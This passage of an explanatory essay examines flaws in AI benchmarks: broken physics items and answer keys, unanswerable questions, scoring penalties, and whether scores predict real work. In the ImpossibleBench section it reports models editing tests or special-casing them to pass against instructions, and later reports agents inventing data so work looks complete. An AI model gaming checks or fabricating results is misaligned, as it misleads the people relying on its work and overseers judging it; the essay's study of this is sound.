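An item can go wrong in three ways. First, the question may be faulty. It may leave out something needed for an answer, or, like one chemistry question, give molecular masses that make the problem unsolvable. Second, the answer key may be wrong. The key for a physics question about the apparent angles between stars was −√2, although the quantity can't be negative. The question's author had done the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the last line, and the answer should have been 2 − √2. Third, the grading program may reject a correct answer even when the question and key are fine. In another physics benchmark, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the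 program gave it no credit, although the key, √6P/18, is the same number.

The last two examples come from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study. It tested GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, on six physics benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed every question the model got wrong on every attempt. One of the four is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and the others draw on existing exercises and exams.

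| Benchmark | Questions tested | Failed and reviewed | Faulty question or wrong key | Grading error | Real model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Different kinds of faults need different fixes. A better grading program would fix most of the problems in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics without new work by physicists. For Humanity's Last Exam, it would have changed 4 of 98 verdicts, and an expert has to deal with the rest.

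Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after they removed the 86 faulty questions, leaving 116 of the original 202. The model got about 96 questions right per attempt before the change and about 91 after it, so the score rose because there were fewer questions to fail.

If the 86 questions were broken, removing them was right, and 78.7% is the more accurate figure. But the verdicts are not very secure. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer decided. The reviewers also saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have swayed them. If 20 of the 86 questions were in fact sound and the model answered them wrongly, its score would be about 67%.

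The study's results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, are more convincing. Experts checked every question, whether or not the model had failed it, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score, graded the same way before and after these changes, rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### What the audits leave open

Unlike Guo's study of images, none of these text audits compares the same questions with and without a failure filter. Doing that for Humanity's Last Exam would mean checking a sample of the submitted questions that models answered correctly. Without such a sample, nobody knows how many of the faults come from the filter and how many from the difficulty of writing graduate-level questions.

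The comparison between physics benchmarks doesn't settle whether filtering for questions that models fail causes the faults. Reviewers found faults in 43% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam and in 13% to 26% of those drawn from existing exercises, as one would expect if the filter caused them. But they also found faults in 60% of CMT-Benchmark and in 21 of 56 questions from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Ansari and colleagues describe both benchmarks only as written by experts. "Humanity's Last Exam" also reports that its 15.4% disagreement rate is in line with those of other well-known benchmarks, including some not filtered by model failure.

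Corrections are almost bound to raise a model's score if reviewers check only the questions it failed, because they can find wrong answer keys that lowered the score but none that raised it. A wrong key can raise the score if the model makes the same mistake as the question's author. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the discarded questions correctly despite a wrong key. That supports removing those questions, but it doesn't show whether the keys were right for the questions the model passed.

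The text evidence establishes that a low score on a benchmark built from questions that models fail may be due in large part to flaws in the benchmark. GPT-5.6-Sol's score of 47%, for example, greatly understated its ability in physics.

### Finding faults in the pattern of answers

Benchmark makers can search for faulty items by comparing strong and weak models. Stronger models match the answer key more often than weaker ones on sound items, but tend to match it less often when the key is wrong.

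Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they described the chance P that a model matches the key by a curve:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. As before, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The chance that a very weak model matches the key, perhaps by guessing, is c, and the chance that a very strong model does is d. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If 0 fits the answers better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, and the item goes on a list for review.

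Of the 874 items on the list, 81% had either a wrong answer key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items not on the list. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 judged the items, and people checked only some of the most suspicious ones, so these percentages may give too much weight to the opinions of strong models.

A benchmark maker can get most of the benefit without the mathematics by counting, for each item, how many of the ten strongest models' answers differ from the answer key. Of the 200 items with the highest counts, 91.5% were faulty. Comparing many models matters more than the mathematics. With 57 models, 97% of the full method's top 100 items were faulty, but with 7 models only 71% were.

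The method can also flag a sound question. On a very hard question, weak models may guess and sometimes be right, while strong models all make the same plausible mistake. Land and Bikel therefore use their list to choose questions for reviewers to check, and do not change any answer keys based on it.

This kind of check should come before filtering for questions that models fail. Once every model fails a question, strong and weak models get the same score on it, so there is no curve to fit. We can still check whether the models agree with each other. If they all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is worth rechecking, whereas scattered wrong answers are more typical of a hard question.

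Faulty items can also favor a model that has memorized the wrong answer keys. In Land and Bikel's data, one reward model, a kind of model that grades other models' answers, matched 78% of the suspicious keys on the benchmarks that test such graders, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the benchmark's items, including the wrong keys. On the ministry's filtered test, a model that had memorized the keys would score higher than models that hadn't, which can't get much above 67%.

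### Whether expert review repairs the damage

People who build benchmarks from questions that models fail can reply that experts review those questions and remove the faulty ones, and that the rest are hard for good reasons.

Guo's results support part of this. He took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed. According to both relabelings, 444 of them showed only the labeled object. Classifiers not used in the filtering got 44% of these 444 right, compared with 22% of all 5,735. So some of the images that most classifiers failed are sound but hard, and a careful check can find them. ImageNet-A also supports this conclusion.

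A quick check is not enough, however. ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark built from items that models failed, removed 2,280 images with debatable labels before its release. Guo still found that 32% of the images ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Humanity's Last Exam had up to three reviewers per question in its first round, and experts still dispute roughly one in seven of its answer keys.

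The formula shows why reviewers must catch a larger share of faults after filtering to leave the test equally sound. Suppose the ministry's reviewers catch 80% of faulty items and wrongly throw out 10% of sound ones. If they review all 1,000 items, 10 faulty and 855 sound ones remain, so 1.2% of the remaining items are faulty. If they review only the 143 or so items that survived the filter, about 10 faulty and 86 sound ones remain, so 10% are faulty. To reach 1.2% again, they would have to catch about 98% of the faults.

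To catch nearly every fault, more than one person has to solve each question from scratch. For *HLE-Verified*, two outside teams, whose members mostly had master's degrees or doctorates, independently proposed repairs, and in-house experts chose between them. More than a quarter of the exam was still uncertain afterwards. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of CritPt's 70 questions because they lacked experts in the remaining subfields.

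Filtering saves work, since the ministry would have 143 items to check instead of 1,000. It can save much of that work without building its test from the failures, much as Lelièvre and colleagues did with the Chilean teacher exams. The ministry's reviewers could start with the items that most models fail, correct the keys where possible, and keep the sound items in the full test with the ones that models pass. They should also check a random sample of the passed items, because some models will have given the same wrong answer as the key.

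## Questions that have no answer

Some of the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam had no correct answer because their writers had left something out. Other test makers write such questions on purpose and give credit to a model that declines to answer, identifies what is missing or corrects the question. Experts still have to check the answer key, which for these questions records that no answer exists and why.

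A professional standard helps decide which unanswerable questions to include. A question belongs in a test if practitioners meet others like it at work and would broadly agree on the right response. One written only because models get it wrong lowers scores without testing anything the job requires.

### Missing information

A nurse asks a pharmacist how much of a medicine to give a child. The doctor has prescribed 15 milligrams per kilogram, but the nurse doesn't mention the child's weight. The pharmacist should ask for it, and might add that a 20-kilogram child would need 300 milligrams. A model that silently assumes 20 kilograms would recommend twice the prescribed dose for a 10-kilogram child. Noticing that the weight is missing is part of the pharmacist's job, so a test for a pharmacist's assistant should include questions like this.

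*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, an early test of this ability. In the previous version, each question came with a paragraph that always contained the answer, so a system only had to pick the phrase that seemed most closely related. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that the paragraph did not answer, written by paid workers, each with a tempting wrong answer nearby. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question is what the treaty was called, and the Act is the tempting wrong answer.

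On the new test, people scored 89.5 and the best system scored 66.3, with partial credit for overlapping words. The same design had scored 85.8 on the old test. A program could have scored 48.9 on the new test without reading anything, by never giving an answer, because about half of the questions had none.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions in total. They took 17 datasets from earlier work and made the other three by deleting background information from mathematics and science problems. Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Across the models and datasets, this share ranged from nearly 100% on a set of questions about things nobody knows to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, and a Llama model with 405 billion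 parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. The extra training raised accuracy but lowered abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but the model then made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. Part of the problem is therefore that models don't act on these signs of uncertainty, which may be easier to change than a failure to detect unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention just by describing in the model's instructions when it should not answer.

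The models in these studies are now several generations old. The grading was also fairly rough. A small language model decided whether each response counted as an abstention, and it was right in 88% of the cases people checked. A bare "I can't answer" counted, although it wouldn't be much help to the nurse. A professional test should also check that the model asks for the weight.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses a good method for writing such items. It takes solvable language puzzles and deletes one example from each to make an unsolvable version, so the two versions differ in only one place. A pharmacy test could do the same with the child's weight. The model would have to calculate the dose when the weight is given and ask for the weight when it is missing, so a model that always asked would fail half the items.

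### False premises

Clients who have read old leaflets or websites sometimes ask a lawyer which form to file under a statute that has since been repealed. The lawyer should say that the statute is no longer in force and explain what replaced it, rather than answer "I don't know."

If a model's training data ends before a law is repealed, the model can find out about the repeal only by searching. Test makers should therefore date each item, state whether the model may search, and recheck the answer key whenever the law changes.

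BullshitBench v2 contains 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports results for over 80 of them. Extended reasoning made models worse at spotting the nonsense in most model families outside Anthropic's. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time.

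This shows that developers can improve the behavior a lot, but it is weak evidence for a law firm. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. The firm would also need to know how often the model objects to a perfectly good question. And its clients are more likely to cite a repealed statute than to talk nonsense. (False premises were also among the failures that Kelly and colleagues collected for Humanity's First Exam.)

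*PhantomBench* (2026), which uses questions about concepts that don't exist, makes a better case for made-up subjects. It reports that a model's behavior on these questions reliably predicts its behavior on rare real concepts. If so, imaginary statutes could help predict how a model handles obscure real ones. But a test maker whose blueprint has plenty of obscure real items, as the education ministry's does, can measure that directly.

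### Tasks that cannot be done as specified

A head teacher asks for a timetable that puts nine classes in eight rooms at the same time, with one class per room. Anyone who has made timetables has had requests like this. The right response is to explain the conflict and suggest what could change, such as moving one class to the afternoon. A timetable that looks finished but puts two classes in the same room is the worst response.

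Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this in programming with *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, two existing benchmarks in which a model writes code and a set of tests checks it, and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct result is 2 but the altered test requires 3. They told models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed had broken the rules.

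OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong expected result, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned its expected result.

These rates depend heavily on what the model is told and allowed to do. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, instructions to stop and explain any flawed test cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. In the main SWE-bench experiment, models had to keep working for a fixed number of turns and got feedback on each failed test. When Zhong and colleagues let them stop and call for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. So much of GPT-5's 54% came from having no approved way to give up. An office that uses such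 a model should provide one, and a benchmark should offer the model the same option it would have in the office.

Zhong and colleagues also checked that their SWE-bench tasks were impossible by running the original correct solution, and an empty one, against the altered tests. They dropped any task where either solution passed, which removed 8.8% of the tasks whose tests expected one wrong result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. Writers of impossible timetables need a similar check, since a head teacher may find a solution they missed.

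### Problems nobody has solved

A patient with a rare disease asks which of two drugs works better, but nobody has compared them. Doctors face questions like this fairly often. A good doctor says that the evidence is missing, explains what is known about each drug, and helps the patient choose. A medical benchmark can include the question if the answer key requires all three. Finding out which drug works better would take a clinical trial, which is a researcher's job.

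Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, give models unsolved questions in the hope that the models will solve them. (This is not the Nie who worked on *Adversarial NLI*.) They started with about 3 million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and kept older ones with many views and votes, which left 33,916. One language model then tried to answer each question, and another judged whether the answer was likely to be right and whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle. This screening left 7,685 questions, from which people chose 500.

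Questions with missing information or false premises should fail that screening. The 500 questions probably have answers, so a model that abstained on all of them would be honest but would answer none correctly. The researchers also selected for failure by keeping only questions that the first model had probably got wrong.

Grading is the hard part because there is no answer key. Nie and colleagues use language models to reject bad answers before people review the rest. They tested several versions of this screening on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which does have an answer key. Some of the answers in that key are wrong, so the comparison is slightly less reliable. Only 40% of the answers approved by the most precise version were right, and it approved only about a quarter of the right answers. The ranking of five models also changed a lot depending on which version was used for grading.

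The best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the UQ questions. Across all the models, answers to 144 questions passed. People were able to check 91 of these and accepted 10, including six in mathematics. A common fault in the rest was citing references that don't exist.

Someone might object that only unsolved problems can keep measuring progress, because a good enough model will get every question right on an exam whose writers already know the answers. Nie and colleagues make a related argument that exam writers who chase difficulty end up with artificial questions, while an unsolved question is hard and also matters to the person who asked it. A correct answer is therefore useful even if it doesn't change a model's rank on a leaderboard.

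This is a good reason to give unsolved problems to models, and it may be the best test for a laboratory that wants a research assistant. But a school or a pharmacy learns very little from it. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among recent achievements of AI. A school can't infer from this that a model will read a worksheet correctly. Most models also had no confirmed solutions on UQ in 2025, so nobody could rank them.

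Ordinary tasks, like unsolved problems, can make a test without a ceiling. A lesson plan, for example, can nearly always be better. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a test of office work that compares models' results in pairs and turns the outcomes into a chess-style rating, which has no maximum.

### How many unanswerable items to include

Suppose that a test is right to include unanswerable items. The number of them can still decide which model wins. Model A gets 90% of answerable items right but abstains on only 20% of unanswerable ones. Model B gets 60% right and abstains on 95%. If u is the share of unanswerable items, the scores are

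A: 90% × (1 − u) + 20% × u

B: 60% × (1 − u) + 95% × u

The two are equal when u is about 29%. Two existing tests have a higher share of unanswerable questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) has 1,032 unanswerable questions, from websites such as Quora, and 2,337 answerable ones, so u is about 31%. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sample of AbstentionBench in which 44.7% of the questions are unanswerable.

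| Unanswerable share | Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The Moscow teaching benchmark, if its writers kept to their rules | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | Invented | 83% | 63.5% |
| 31% | *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* | 69% | 71% |
| 45% | *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* | 59% | 76% |
| 49% | SQuAD 2.0 | 56% | 77% |
| 50% | Invented | 55% | 77.5% |

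None of these tests based its share of unanswerable questions on a count of the questions people ask at work. A professional test needs that count for the same reason it needs data on how often lawyers draft contracts.

Google searches give a rough idea of how many questions have no answer. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) notes that the makers of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, marked 14% of them as bad questions. At 14%, A would lead by 80% to 65%. But that 14% may include searches that are not questions. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 searches from the same collection that had no answer and found that 20 were not questions, including one for a Mariah Carey tour.

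For the same study, legal experts reviewed 573 unanswerable questions about companies' privacy policies. About a third of the relevant questions were too vague. Of those that were relevant and clear, 95.7% were about something that a privacy policy should cover but the company's policy didn't. A lawyer would want to tell a client about such an omission, so these questions are well suited to a legal test.

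The education ministry could ask experienced teachers to review 400 randomly chosen requests from colleagues. If they found 48 that nobody could answer as written, the share would be 12%, give or take about three points, and the ministry would reserve 120 of its 1,000 items for such requests.

One way to avoid choosing a share of unanswerable questions is to score items in pairs. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a benchmark of questions about pictures that reports "dual accuracy", which credits a model only if it answers the solvable version of a question and abstains on the unsolvable one. Model A could get at most 20% on this measure, and B would get at least 55%. Scoring in pairs is a good way to catch models that always answer or always abstain, but it makes both abilities count equally. A school where only one request in eight is unanswerable might still be better off with A.

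### Penalties for wrong answers

A model should also abstain on questions that do have answers when it can't answer them correctly. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks classify what is wrong with a question, and instead studies why a particular model can't answer it. Many of the ministry's rarely documented items are questions that a teacher could answer but a model might not be able to.

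Ordinary scoring discourages models from saying "I don't know". That answer gets zero, the same as a wrong one, so a guess can't lower the score and may raise it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

Some exams for people take points off for mistakes, as the American SAT used to. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

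p − L × (1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, answering pays only above 75% confidence. At 80% the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and at 70% the expected loss is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which must be a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

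A later version of that paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reports an experiment with 4,326 factual questions and four leading models from late 2025. Each question stated the scoring rule, so the models could decide when to guess. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero and would have scored higher by not answering any of the questions.

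The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce errors, which was to have the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. When the questions didn't mention the scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But with 1 point off for each mistake, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

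Models have since become better at this, though unevenly. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge in business, law, health and other fields, and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three models scored above zero at launch. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and 81% of the rest incorrectly instead of abstaining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, with 54 points out of 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but scores only 46 points.

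These figures imply that Claude answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and Gemini about 5%. With these error rates, a reader can rescore both models under other penalties, assuming the models would still answer the same questions.

| Points off for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but someone who can't check the answers may well prefer Gemini. A model told about a higher penalty might guess less, so Claude's 2 points are probably too low.

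The penalty for wrong answers can also affect the ranking more than the share of unanswerable items does. With 10% unanswerable items, model A beat model B by 83% to 63.5%. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and an abstention scores zero on every item, answerable or not. Suppose also that when the models fail an answerable item, A guesses and B abstains. Out of 100 items, A gets 81 right and 17 wrong, for 30 points. B gets 54 right and an average of 0.5 wrong, for 52.5 points.

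The penalty should therefore reflect how serious a mistake would be on the job. Practice analyses already collect something close to this in their ratings of how critical each task is. For work in the same hospital, a benchmark might deduct 9 points for a wrong dose and none for a weak suggestion for the staff newsletter.

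## Whether a high score predicts useful work

Even if a test has the right questions, sound answer keys and sensible penalties, a school may still not know whether to buy the model. To find out whether the model improves its work, the school can measure whether the finished work is good enough to use, whether teachers save time after checking the model's output, or whether they make better decisions with its help. The answers may differ, because a model can write excellent reports in seconds and still save no time if they take a teacher as long to check as to write.

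To check a score against an outcome like these, evaluators need both measurements for the same models. The education ministry could give each of ten models to a different group of teachers, record how many minutes each model saves, and see whether higher-scoring models save more. If they do, psychometricians call that evidence of criterion validity. Evaluators can also check a single test question, such as one about dyslexia. They would compare how often model A deals properly with real requests about dyslexia after answering the question correctly and after answering it wrongly. If the two rates are the same, the question doesn't predict how well the model handles those requests.

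### Why a pass means less for a model

Researchers have checked for decades whether people's exam scores predict how well they later do their jobs. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) mentions research on how American doctors' licensing exam scores relate to their later professional success.

A hospital can also infer that a nurse who passes has the everyday abilities that exams take for granted, such as reading a label or remembering what the patient said ten minutes ago. A language model may pass and still lack them, because abilities that usually occur together in people may not occur together in a model, as the results of Humanity's First Exam showed.

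OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that any two exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. A model that has read enough exam questions can answer new ones with much shallower reasoning than a person needs, and the person's deeper reasoning is what carries over to the job.

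GPT-4's bar exam results fit this argument. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martinez, who pointed out that, compared with practicing lawyers, GPT-4 did worst on the essays. The essays are the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work.

The point about shallow reasoning is less convincing now that models make formally verified progress on famous math problems, but the argument doesn't depend on it. However well a model reasons, a pass is evidence of untested abilities only if somebody has shown that models that pass tend to have them. Narayanan and Kapoor instead wanted researchers to study professionals who use the models at work.

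### Exam questions and hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tried to measure how well benchmark scores predict useful work in medicine. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on benchmarks made from medical exams. The most used was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam, each with a short description of a patient.

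For each question, Alaa and colleagues searched a large academic hospital's records for ten notes in which a doctor had settled on the same drug or diagnosis as the answer key. They then tested whether models could reach the doctor's decision from the rest of the record.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
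| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the others if every question had its ten cases. For PMY MedLlama, 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 9% gives the 36% it got right overall. These figures are approximate because of rounding.

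Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict success on similar real cases, because the fourth column is only a little higher than the third. That comparison understates how well MedQA predicts success, since the third column includes the cases in the fourth. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with a difference of 27 to 36 points for four of the seven models. A right answer about a disease is therefore some evidence that these models can handle patients who have it.

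The total scores did much worse at ranking the models. The correlation between MedQA and hospital accuracy across the seven models is −0.06, which is practically zero, although Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest. Without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the hospital notes, the correlation is 0.18. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.06 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.7, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

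Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on the exam. Alaa and colleagues suggest three reasons. Real notes don't come with answer options, and adding more options to the MedQA questions lowered every model's score. Real notes also contain many details irrelevant to the decision. Finally, MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis compared with treatment. A better blueprint would fix that last problem, but the other two come from the form of the questions. Part of the drop may also come from the matching, because two patients on the same drug can need different decisions.

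To get better data, Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, so that patients' records stay in the hospital. A hospital could then choose the benchmark that works best for patients like its own.

### The same models with and without users

A doctor writing a note knows which details matter, but patients describing their own symptoms may not. An Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested how much difference this makes. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK acted out medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course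 of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Participants were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or relied on what they already knew.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
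| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose what to do about as well as the people with chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Relevant conditions were lost at two stages. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, down from 95% when they had the whole scenario. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants then left relevant conditions that the model had mentioned out of their answers, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of these were right, so participants had to choose among them without knowing any medicine. In an extreme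 case, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Having a language model play the patient did little to predict the results either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than the human participants did.

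The study has limits. It tested three models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. Three models are also too few to show whether a model with a higher MedQA score helps its users more. The study instead compared topics, and found that a model's users did no better on the topics where the model scored well.

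Professionals might not have used the models much better, although they would at least know which symptoms to mention. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model made only slightly better diagnoses than physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

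The results partly support the claim that a test's content should come from what the profession requires. The models alone were much better at naming conditions than at choosing what to do, and a test based on the job of a medical helpline would have found that weakness. But a test would have to include users to show that they leave out symptoms and ignore correct suggestions, however representative its exam questions were.

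### Samples of paid work

Another way to measure usefulness more directly is to have models do tasks from real jobs and ask experts to judge the results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *GDPval*. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, an approach Kan and colleagues object to. In each sector they chose about five occupations, taking those with the highest total pay among occupations where at least 60% of the work was digital. They calculated that share by having GPT-4o classify each task in O*NET as digital or not, and weighting the tasks by O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency.

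This produced a list of 44 occupations. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience then wrote 30 tasks for each, based on work they had done. A task consists of a request, usually with files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task. Other professionals reviewed each task at least three times, and the writers matched their tasks to O*NET's list to make sure they covered most of the occupation.

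For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour. The experts judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be at least as good as the professional's. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. They may sometimes have guessed which work was the model's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

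GDPval follows a professional standard more closely than most benchmarks, and it has a human baseline, which the Moscow teaching benchmark lacked. It still has some of the usual weighting problems, since every occupation gets the same number of tasks. The graded set has only five tasks per occupation, so if a model matched professionals about half the time, the margin of error on its score for one occupation would be more than 40 percentage points either way.

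The tasks are also tidier than real work. Each request contains all the context the model needs, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask a client or colleague questions. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to find out what the task is, and found that models did worse with less context.

The scoring rule sets how complete an answer must be to get credit. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, gave models 615 questions from business-school cases and checked the answers against lists of points from the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 88% of the points on average, but covered every point on only 50% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the figures were 82% and 32%. The difference between the two models would be small for someone who wants a first draft, but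 large for someone who wants to send the answer straight to a client.

### From good work to saved time

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time the models could save. In one of their scenarios, an expert asks a model to do the task, reviews the result and does the work from scratch if it isn't good enough. If the task takes H hours, the review takes R hours and the result is good enough with probability w, the expected time is

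R + (1 − w) × H

For a seven-hour task, w = 47.6% and a one-hour review, the formula gives about 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. If the review takes more than 3.3 hours, the expert would be faster without the model. The formula also assumes that the expert notices every bad result.

These are calculations, and OpenAI didn't time experts working this way. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers doing 16 tasks, such as analyzing data and designing a logo, with any tools they liked. Those who used AI to help with steps of their usual process worked 24.3% faster. Those who had it do whole tasks worked 17.7% slower, mostly because of the time they spent checking and fixing the results. About a quarter of the recorded activities involved AI, so both figures come from few people, and the tools are from 2025. But the figures show why one score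 can't predict the time saved, since the same model can save or waste time depending on how much of the job people give it.

Agents that did the tasks alone were at least 88% faster than people and cost at least 90% less. Their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to make it look complete. Invented data slows the review, because the reviewer has to check the source of every number.

### Freelance projects

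The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do whole freelance jobs. Mazeika et al. (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* because it was unclear how progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning translates into economic value. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, its 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and have a combined value of $144,000. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewelry designs and web apps. People compare the agent's work on each project with that of the professional who was paid to do it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

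The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

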